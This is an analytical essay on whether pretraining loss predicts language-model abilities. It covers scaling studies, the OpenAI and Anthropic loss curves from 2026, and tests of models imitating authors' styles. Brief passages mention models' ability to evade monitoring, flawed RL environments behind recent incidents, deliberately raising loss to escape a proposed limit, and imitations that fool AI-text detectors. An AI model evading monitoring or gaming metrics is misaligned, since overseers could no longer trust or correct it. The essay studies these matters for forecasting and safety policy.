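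In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out what changes this curve, varying one part of the training at a time. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer usually made only a minor difference, as did replacing a Transformer with Mamba, which has a quite different design. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had little or no effect. Two models trained to the same loss should therefore have closely matching losses on a test if they were trained on the same text, but not necessarily otherwise.

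A model's loss on the correct answers can be predictable even when the model can't answer the questions. On ARC Challenge, the loss of the Mamba models followed the power law throughout, but their accuracy never rose above chance.

The text used to measure loss can matter as much as the text used for training. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, which is filtered English web text, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection that includes code. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models did better at a given loss on code. On HellaSwag, the two groups did equally well at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models did much better at a given loss on code.

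This is probably because C4 contains very little code. To match a RedPajama model's loss on code, a C4 model has to be larger or train longer, which also makes it better at English. Both comparisons use the same models and scores, but which models count as equal depends on the measure used.

Huang and colleagues found a tidy line across developers even though they used different training texts. Most large developers probably train on similar broad mixtures of web pages, books, code and scientific papers, which would help explain the result. Huang and colleagues also matched the measured text to each area, which removes much of the problem caused by differences in training text.

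A broad test can hide uneven progress across subjects. Held and colleagues trained models on Nemotron-CC, a mixture of real and machine-rewritten web text. As computation increased a hundredfold, loss on MMLU's science and engineering questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56, while loss on the humanities questions fell almost twice as much, from 3.16 to a projected 1.61.

When researchers control the text more tightly, loss predicts average scores well but ranks models less well. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares ways of stretching a limited supply of training text. Its models fell on one curve relating loss to average accuracy, whatever their size or method. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests seven ways of altering the training text. All seven models had higher average accuracy than the model trained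 on unaltered text, but ranking them by loss and by accuracy gave different orders. Individual benchmarks were too noisy to distinguish methods with similar scores.

Post-training can also change how models rank relative to their pretraining loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small. Models with lower pretraining loss usually did better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, but in three of the five groups, at least one model with lower loss did worse than a model with higher loss.

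### Predicting scores without going through loss

If loss is only a step on the way from computation to ability, forecasters could try skipping it. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple, with 130 training runs of models with up to 17 billion parameters. They held the number of training tokens per parameter fixed and fitted

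−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. C is training computation, and A and α are constants for each benchmark.

The researchers fitted the formula to smaller runs and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The predictions were off by 2.0% on average. Two methods that first predicted a loss and then converted it to accuracy were off by 6.4% and 6.7%, because errors in the first step carried over into the second. The paper elsewhere reports an average error of 4.7% for the direct formula over twelve benchmarks, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

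The result doesn't make loss a poor guide to accuracy. In the same experiments, loss and similar measures accounted for more than 95% of the variation in accuracy. When everything else about training stays the same, computation largely determines loss, so either can predict the score. Suppose the reducible loss is R = B/C^a. Substituting this into the direct formula gives

−ln Q = A × (R/B)^(α/a)

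If α and a are equal, accuracy is exp(−c × reducible loss), where c is a constant. Strict scoring of long answers produces the same kind of curve.

When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 alone, the models stayed at chance on code and mathematics. The amount of computation used in training would not have revealed this, but the models' loss on code probably would have. Like the other formulas, the direct formula only predicts how an ability grows once it exists, because the researchers left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance.

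### Models with equal perplexity and different release dates

Most of these comparisons use base models, while people mostly use post-trained models. Mowshowitz and others object that models could keep improving at the same base perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a LessWrong post from November 2026, Ivanov estimates how fast they improve.

The sample consists of 19 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All are open-weight (anyone can download them), were released between January 2025 and July 2026, and have 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov included every such model with an available base model and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organization Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The only exception was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the available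 machine.

Ivanov then fitted a straight-line formula:

index score = a − b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date)

The log-perplexity is adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90), and c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. This means that if two models have equally good base models, the one released a year later should score about 6.9 points higher. For scale, Epoch AI describes 8 points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

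Over the reasoning era, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. About 6.9 of those points, or 52% (interval 35% to 75%), came without any improvement in base perplexity. The other 6.4 accompanied better pretraining.

The division is only approximate. The 13.3 is based on only the best models at each date, while the 6.9 comes from all 19. The formula also adds the two effects separately, although a better base model might gain more from the same post-training. The release date stands for everything that changed over those 18 months, including better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and training aimed at the benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that such training can make its index overestimate some models, and mentions evidence of it among open-weight models.

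Epoch AI also reports that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Perplexity alone is not enough to rank finished models, because a newer model can beat an older one whose base model has lower perplexity. Perplexity and release date together predict a model's average benchmark score well, but an average can't show when a particular ability appeared.

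Ivanov also checked whether the choice of text mattered. Toby Ord had objected that OpenAI measured perplexity only on code, and that recent models train more heavily on code. Ivanov measured it on three mixtures of text, one of web pages, one of code and one of miscellaneous material. Each combined three datasets, all more recent than anything the models had trained on. Perplexities on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the main result hardly changed between them. Perplexities on individual datasets did not always correlate as strongly. The check doesn't contradict the reversals that Lourie and colleagues found, because those involved one training text with almost no code, and the 19 reasoning models presumably all trained on plenty of code.

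If the result carried over to closed models, the kind of limit on base perplexity that Pachocki proposes could at most slow progress to about half its present rate, with a range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is not sure that it does. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and some of their yearly gain may come from adopting methods that other companies found first. The balance may also have shifted at the closed companies. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

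Developers could also respond to a limit by making perplexity worse on purpose. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Developers would also have more reason to spend on post-training. The 19 models were developed without such a limit, so they are of little help in predicting how quickly post-training would improve under one.

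## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Ivanov's comparison covers only models that anyone can download. The strongest models are closed, and their developers rarely publish their losses. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's losses going back to GPT-3.5, though doing so showed competitors where the company stood. Kaplan responded on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve and comparisons that count against relying on loss alone.

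### The levels and the abilities Pachocki ties to them

OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The published figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's internal code, which the company kept out of training. The losses and abilities in the table come from a German summary, KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The other two columns are calculated from the losses. The "typical probability" is exp(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

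| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | above 45% | Large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
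| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Chain-of-thought reasoning means writing out intermediate steps before giving an answer. OpenAI later built its reasoning models on this ability.

Pachocki prefers perplexity to benchmarks because models soon score close to the maximum on any benchmark, while perplexity has remained the same measure for years. Pachocki also says that falling perplexity has reliably come before new abilities. For example, soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematical problems began to appear one after another in a single thread on the company's chat system.

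Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones and suspects that nobody is testing for them yet. One candidate is AI research, in which case lower loss would help developers lower the loss further. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) quotes the essay's suggestion that a "similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could come as soon as 2027.

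KIberblick lists several limitations that the essay also names. Each company measures loss on its own data, so the numbers can't be compared between companies. A loss doesn't show which tasks a model can do. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but leaves its perplexity unchanged. Nobody knows the entropy floor, and if the models are close to it, small improvements in loss could correspond to large leaps in ability.

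### Abilities matched to levels afterwards

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, objected to the chart. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

The objection counts against treating the chart as a tested theory, though not against claim (a), that lower perplexity goes with more ability. Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses after both were known, and there are only four levels. Over the same years, OpenAI also improved its training data and post-training, and used more computation. Ranking the abilities by any of these, or by date, would give the same order.

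Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is better in one respect, because he made it in advance. But he didn't name an ability, so almost any impressive result from a model in that range would seem to confirm it. A real test would need a list of tasks that current models fail, the loss at which models should begin to succeed, and a scoring rule. Du and colleagues could give a threshold of 2.2 for exam questions because they had tested dozens of models on both sides of it.

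Proofs are an extreme case of strict scoring, since one bad step can ruin a proof. A modest improvement in the model could therefore produce many more solutions, all just as new and useful, even though the mathematics results look like evidence for claim (b), that some abilities appear abruptly as perplexity falls. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and the model gets each step right independently. If it gets 97% of steps right, it completes 0.2% of such proofs. At 99%, it completes 13%. On 1,000 open problems, it would go from about two solutions to about 134. These numbers are only an illustration, because real problems vary in difficulty and models can correct their own mistakes.

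Comparing the new model with the old one also doesn't isolate the effect of loss. If the new model had better post-training as well as a better base, the fall in loss can't explain all of the improvement.

Finally, the text used to measure loss is code, while the abilities range from conversation to mathematics. In Huang and colleagues' comparison of published models, loss predicted scores best when the text matched the subject of the test, and loss on code predicted scores on knowledge tests much less well. Loss on code could still track general progress within one company if all abilities improve together, but it would then measure any one ability less directly.

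### A flat stretch and a steep one

Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Tom Cunningham at the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The first line covers two different periods. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other. It then hardly changed, and Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had a similar loss to GPT-4 almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss. The loss began to fall steadily again with GPT-5.3, followed by a large drop by GPT-6.2 and another in a model OpenAI has not released.

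OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics, programming and long tasks during the years when their loss stayed flat. This is the clearest evidence that perplexity doesn't determine what a finished model can do. Mowshowitz attributes almost all of this progress to post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. He notes that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small.

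A small sample is unlikely to explain the steep part. Suppose the sample has 100,000 tokens and the difference between two models' losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats per token. If tokens are independent, the standard error of the average difference is 0.5/√100,000, or about 0.0016. The fall from 0.90 to 0.76 is almost 90 times that. Tokens in code are not independent, so the true error is larger, but it would have to be dozens of times larger to produce such a fall by chance. Sample size matters more for the flat part, where some models differ by only 0.002. A small sample may also be unrepresentative of code in general, which a more precise average would not correct.

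If OpenAI's figures don't correct for GPT-4o's new tokenizer, the flat part of the curve could look flatter than it was. If the new tokenizer cut the test code into 3% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as before would have a 3% higher loss per token. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 would then correspond to about 0.877 with the old tokenizer, an improvement over GPT-4 of about 0.03, most of which the chart doesn't show. The change would not account for the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

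A doubt that is harder to dismiss arises because OpenAI measured loss only on code. If its recent models trained more heavily on code, they should predict code better even if they improved at nothing else, so the chart could partly show a change in the training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, assume without argument that loss on a fixed text cannot fairly compare models trained on different data. They therefore used benchmark scores to compare small models trained on public collections of text from different years. At the largest amount of computation they tested, 10¹⁹ operations, better data between 2019 and 2025 brought the same gain as multiplying computation by 12.0. Better model designs and training methods were equivalent to multiplying it by only 3.7. If data matter that much, a change in data could easily move a loss curve.

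The best available evidence is Ivanov's finding that open-weight models' perplexities on code and on other text correlated strongly. This makes it less likely that a large fall in loss on code reflects improvement on code alone. But those models came from many developers, and the correlation doesn't show how much one company changed its training mixture between two particular years. Losses for the same 13 OpenAI models on recent news or fiction would be much better evidence.

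*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, also gives an ordinary explanation for a real acceleration. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it trained a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied all the improvements it had accumulated, and then used computing capacity it had not been able to use well before. The gap of five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 is consistent with outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months.

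gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but calls it the hypothesis other explanations have to beat. It fits the timing well. It also makes the steep line a poor basis for extrapolation, since a company can use up a backlog only once. At 0.156 a year, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months. At 0.022 a year, it would take 2.7 years. Averaged over the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by about 0.06 a year, which would put the same step about one year away.

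### Models with equal loss and different scores

Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models from the flat stretch with their scores on an index of general ability that Anthropic uses internally. The losses and scores below appear in a Japanese report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and The Rupture Brief gives the same figures for GPT-4o and o1.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Loss | Index score |
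|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | Yes | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | about 0.902 | 149 |

Anthropic adapted its index from the one published by Epoch AI. Both use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, this puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, and it works even if no model has taken every test. In its usual form, the expected score is

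score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (c − d)))

where c is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a were 0.1, a model 10 points below the difficulty would score 27%, and a model 12 points above it would score 77%. Those two models are 22 points apart, like GPT-4o and o3.

The version of the index that Anthropic used to evaluate its Claude Mythos Preview model covered about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were internal, so outsiders can't recompute the index. Too few tests link Anthropic's data to Epoch AI's for the two scales to be comparable, so o3's 22-point lead can't be converted to points on the public index that Ivanov used.

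GPT-4o and o1 have nearly equal losses, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The 0.002 difference in loss between o3 and GPT-4o is too small to plausibly explain o3's 22-point lead. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that lead to reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have roughly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Seven points of the ten-point gain came with 3.7, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering.

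None of this contradicts claim (a) once we account for post-training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both non-reasoning models, so they are the fairest pair in the table for judging pretraining. GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and scores ten points higher. If scores kept rising at that rate as loss fell, a non-reasoning model would need a loss of about 0.84 to match o3. None of OpenAI's models reached that loss before 2026. The rate comes from a single pair, though, and the two models came out about nine months apart, so GPT-4.5 probably also had better post-training. If claim (c) is true, the rate also isn't constant.

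The curves could also mean that lower loss makes post-training more effective. Pachocki treats GPT-4 as the starting point for reasoning models because its written steps were already useful. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that a model sometimes achieves, so it has little to strengthen in a base model that almost never produces a sound chain of reasoning. The benefit of GPT-4's lower loss might then have appeared only a year and a half later, in o1. To test this, a developer would have to give base models with different losses the same reinforcement learning and compare the gains. The published curves can't distinguish this explanation from one in which the gains from pretraining and post-training simply add up.

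### The unknown floor

Pachocki's point about small improvements near the floor resembles Branwen's argument about the last few bits. OpenAI's figures show how much Pachocki's point depends on where the floor is. The table uses two invented floors and takes 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's range, as the next level.

| Step | Drop in loss | Reducible loss removed, floor at 0.3 | Reducible loss removed, floor at 0.6 |
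|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 0.08 | 12% | 21% |
| GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 | 0.15 | 25% | 48% |
| 0.76 to 0.69 | 0.07 | 15% | 44% |

The next step lowers raw loss slightly less than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did. But it removes a slightly larger share of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.3, and about twice as large a share if the floor is 0.6.

In the quantization model, reducible loss is proportional to n^−α, where n is the number of skills, so these shares can be converted into numbers of skills. With α = 0.34, the value from the Chinchilla fit, the next step would multiply the number of skills by 1.6 if the floor is 0.3 and by 5.4 if it is 0.6. The two estimates differ only in the assumed floor. The published losses put only an upper bound on the floor, which must be below the lowest loss any model has reached.

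The figures therefore can't confirm claim (c), that a given gain is worth more when the score is already good. Pachocki's levels come with descriptions of abilities, not measurements, so nobody can say whether the step from useful reasoning to solving open problems is bigger than the step from fluent conversation to useful reasoning. Kaplan's index measures ability, but the four OpenAI models in the comparison cover only losses from 0.876 to 0.904. A better test would give base models from the whole range, 0.99 to 0.76, identical post-training and then score them on one index.

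### Loss as a research tool and as a limit

Kaplan values loss as a research tool partly because it lets researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The training experiments support this use. Within one company, the test text stays fixed, and researchers know when the tokenizer or the training mixture has changed. Lorica adds that loss has remained a remarkably good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

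Loss also reflects gains from better data and methods, which let developers get more out of each operation and which a count of computation misses. The Chinese report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网, 2026) says Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a figure about 320 times GPT-3's total, and many with far fewer. These included some of the most capable models of their time.

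Kaplan thinks only the slopes of the two companies' loss curves are comparable, because the companies measure loss on different code. Even comparing slopes requires some care, since the slope may differ between an easy text, where little reducible loss remains, and a hard one.

Kaplan also warns that a developer could raise a model's loss without weakening the model, by adjusting the training or the evaluation format. Loss is informative partly because researchers currently have a strong incentive to minimize it. If they had a reason to keep it high, a high loss would no longer be good evidence that a model lacked an ability.

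This matters for the limits Pachocki proposes. Each would hold until developers reached a specific milestone, such as finding a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The next limit would then apply. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3, and would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practice, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

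## Tests of stylistic imitation

OpenAI and Anthropic measured their published losses on code, so their loss curves don't directly measure how well a model imitates a novelist. Yet few abilities are closer to next-token prediction than stylistic imitation. An author's vocabulary, rhythm and habits slightly change the probability of almost every word, so a model that captures them predicts the author's text better.

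### How an author's style affects the loss

Suppose a model has narrowed down the author of a passage to two novelists, A and B, and treats them as equally likely. With each new token, it can update the odds by Bayes' rule:

new odds of A = old odds × (probability that A writes this token) / (probability that B does)

Its prediction for the next token is then an average of the two novelists' probabilities, weighted by how likely each is to be the author. The table uses invented probabilities for "She sat upon the couch whilst", with the first word given.

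| Next token | Probability if A is writing | Probability if B is writing | Odds of A to B afterwards | Prediction with updating | Prediction if the odds stay even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sat | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2 to 1 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| upon | 0.20 | 0.05 | 8 to 1 | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.50 | 8 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| couch | 0.02 | 0.04 | 4 to 1 | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| whilst | 0.03 | 0.006 | 20 to 1 | 0.025 | 0.018 |

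"Couch" is more typical of B, so updating makes the prediction of that token worse. But over the five tokens, updating lowers the loss by an average of 0.04 per token. A real model does not have to do this calculation explicitly, but training favors anything that has the same effect.

Having to infer the author adds little to a model's loss. The updating model gives any passage by A at least half the probability that a model given the author's name would. Its total loss is therefore at most ln 2, or 0.69, higher, however long the passage is. With 10,000 equally likely authors, the increase is at most ln 10,000, or 9.2, which is less than 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens. Modeling exactly how each author writes is much harder, and errors there keep adding to the loss as the passage gets longer.

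Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, used loss alone to tell authors apart. For each of eight authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain, they trained a small model from scratch on about 643,000 tokens of that author's writing. They stopped training each model when its loss reached 3.0, then tested it on books it had not seen. In all ten repetitions, the model trained on a book's author had the lowest loss on that book. The method also assigned the disputed fifteenth Oz book to Ruth Plumly Thompson instead of L. Frank Baum, in line with the accepted view.

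Some of this could reflect subject matter, since a model trained on sea stories will predict other sea stories well. Stropkay and colleagues therefore replaced the content words with a placeholder, leaving only function words such as "the" and "upon", and trained new models. These still reliably distinguished five of the eight authors. Models trained only on content words distinguished six, and models trained only on parts of speech distinguished three. Function words and content words therefore both help identify an author, and grammar alone helps less.

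Larger models are better at picking up a style from a single example. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues tested this in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025). They had one model paraphrase texts in a neutral style. They then showed a second model one paraphrase with its original, followed by another paraphrase, and measured the probability it gave to the second paraphrase's original. That probability should be higher if the same person wrote both originals. On one collection of fan fiction, this method picked the right author 52% of the time with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 70% with an 8-billion-parameter one. In tests of whether two texts had the same author, the average F1 score (out of 100) was 67 at 1 billion parameters, 72 at 8 billion, and 75 with a 24-billion-parameter model from another family. Accuracy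 on corporate emails did not improve with size, possibly because that collection contains many errors.

These experiments test whether a model recognizes a style, which is easier than writing in it. The loss penalizes a model for giving too little probability to words the author uses, but barely penalizes it for giving a little probability to words the author would never use. Suppose a model puts 0.1% of its probability on such words at every token. This adds only 0.001 to its loss, but if the model samples 500 tokens, it has a 39% chance of including at least one of these words. Reducing the 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the loss by just 0.0009 and cuts that chance to 5%. A tiny reduction in loss could therefore make a large difference to a reader if it came from giving these words less probability.

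Small mismatches add up over a long text. If a model's reducible loss on an author's writing is 0.05 nats per token, and its errors are small and evenly spread, each token it writes gives an ideal judge about 0.05 nats of evidence that the author didn't write it. The judge reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about 60 tokens, or after about 600 if the reducible loss is 0.005. Under these assumptions, halving the reducible loss doubles the length of an imitation that can pass. The improvement is gradual, but a test with excerpts of one fixed length could make it look sudden.

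### Early evidence from conversation and parody

Meena, a chatbot that Google announced in January 2020, provided early evidence of a link between perplexity and human judgments of a model's writing. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) describes versions of Meena trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, so "I don't know" could not earn full marks. Each model's score was the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

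Perplexity accounted for 94% of the variation in scores on a fixed set of 1,477 conversations (R² = 0.94, a correlation of about −0.97). When the workers chatted freely with the models, R² was 0.93. The relationship was close to a straight line, with no sudden change. The best version had 2.6 billion parameters and a perplexity of 10.2, and scored 72% in free conversation, compared with 86% for people.

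All the models were variants of one system trained on one dataset, and differed in things like the number of layers, the length of training and the type of Transformer. Adiwardana and colleagues said it was unclear whether the trend would continue at lower perplexities. The score measures sensible conversation, so a chatbot could do well on it without sounding like any particular person.

Filtering the replies and adjusting how the program chose them also raised the score, from 72% to 79%, without changing perplexity. This closed half of the remaining gap to people. The team also asked the best model why it liked the ocean. Searching for the most probable replies mostly produced variations on "I don't like the ocean, I love it." Sampling at random and ranking the results produced replies about snorkeling, the smell of the sea and growing up in the desert. The perplexity was 10.2 in both cases.

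GPT-3 came out a few months later, and Branwen spent part of June 2020 using it to write poems, puns and parodies. Branwen had previously fine-tuned GPT-2 on poetry, but GPT-3 needed only a prompt. It could also parody styles, which Branwen had not seen GPT-2 do. Branwen had typically read a few hundred samples from the smallest GPT-2, or 50 to 100 from the largest, to find one poem worth showing. With GPT-3 and a good prompt, three to five were enough.

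These are rough recollections, but they suggest how a gradual change could look like a new ability. If 1.5% of samples are good, someone who reads ten has a 14% chance of finding a good one. If 20% are good, the chance is 89%. A casual user would probably conclude that GPT-2 couldn't write poetry and GPT-3 could, even though the larger versions of GPT-2 were already improving.

arr.am's *AI Fan Fiction* (2020) describes GPT-3 as particularly good at capturing the feeling of a genre or author, with a hard-boiled detective story about Harry Potter as an example. The blogger selected out the model's many non sequiturs by hand. Readers of a GPT-3 imitation of Terry Pratchett thought the phrasing and pace were right but missed the humor. This fits the idea that models learn frequent patterns first, since rhythm shows in every sentence while a good joke depends on rarer choices.

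Hand-picked samples can show that a model can write a good parody, but not how often it does, because readers never see the rejected samples. They also can't show that a model lacks an ability, because another prompt might have worked. If the author is famous, the model may have seen so much of the author's writing, and so many parodies of it, that it can seem to have absorbed the style when it is only reusing phrases.

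### The style that post-training adds

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) later compared thousands of unselected texts in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They started with 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction and television scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of a text and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the result with the next 500 words of the original, using 66 features of vocabulary, grammar and rhetoric that the linguist Douglas Biber defined. After removing texts for which a model had refused or given an unusable answer, they had 8,290 left.

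The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A classifier using Biber's features identified which of the six models, or a human, had written a text 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. It misclassified only 4.2% of the models' texts as human.

The instruction-tuned models tended to write dense prose full of nouns. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", at 2.1 times the human rate. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. The base versions of Llama were much closer to human rates in both grammar and vocabulary.

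The 70-billion-parameter models were no closer to human style than the 8-billion-parameter ones, although larger models in one family usually have a lower loss. For the base models, this may be partly because their average rates were already close to human ones. Average rates can also miss obvious failures, such as the smaller base model repeating the name "Deborah" 308 times in a single text.

Other comparisons also favor base models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measures each model's distance from human writing relative to the normal difference between two consecutive passages of human text. According to *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which summarizes the results, base models generally did better than instruction-tuned ones, and models did better in English than in Czech. Narrative style was easier to match than some other aspects of writing.

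In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies in the style of social media users. When the prompt contained only a description of the user, a trained classifier distinguished the models' replies from human ones at least 85% of the time. The base models were the hardest to detect. A 70-billion-parameter base model had no clear advantage over smaller ones.

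Giving the model ten of the user's past replies reduced the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts reduced it by another 2 to 10. With the best method for each base model, the classifier was right about 75 to 85% of the time. Base models therefore avoid much of the typical AI style but still don't write quite like people. The less detectable replies were less similar in meaning to what the users had written, so a model could sound more human while being worse at predicting what the person said.

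### Imitating ordinary people from a few examples

Imitating an unknown person is a better test than imitating a famous author, because the model has probably learned little about the unknown person's writing in training. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) used news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs by 400 people. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of a sixth text, and had to write that text in the person's style.

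They also trained classifiers to recognize the authors. The table gives the percentage of texts for which the correct author was among a classifier's top five guesses. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the imitations.

| Genre | Number of authors | Author's own text | Imitation with five samples | Imitation with the summary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 50 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 87.7 |
| Emails | 150 | 79.8 | 59.6 | 28.9 |
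| Forum posts | 100 | 89.7 | 35.6 | 19.1 |
| Blogs | 100 | 95.5 | 44.3 | 19.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models imitate structured writing, such as news and emails, better than informal writing. This is doubtful for news, because the classifiers recognized the journalist 88% of the time even when the model had seen none of the journalist's writing (last column), probably because each journalist covers particular topics. The samples added only 4 points for news, compared with 31 for emails and 25 for blogs. The models did learn something from the samples, but their output in the informal genres remained far from the authors' own texts. Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made little difference.

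The commercial AI detector GPTZero classified between 19% and 54% of Gemini's imitations as human writing, depending on the genre. It did the same for 17% of GPT-4o's emails and less than 1% of its other imitations. The researchers suspect that GPTZero is better at detecting text from OpenAI's models, so this gap may not reflect a difference in how well the two models imitate.

Newer models did not do much better in a similar test. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) chose 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles. They gave six models three reviews by each person and asked for a review of a different kind of product. A program trained to recognize authors measured the distance between the new review and the samples. On average, two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart, and two by different people were 0.371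 apart. An imitation counted as successful if its distance was below 0.265, the cutoff that best separated the two groups.

| Model | Average distance from the samples | Successful imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.449 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 also never succeeded. GPT-5.2's imitations were further from the target than a typical review by another person, so the model's own style influenced them more than the samples did.

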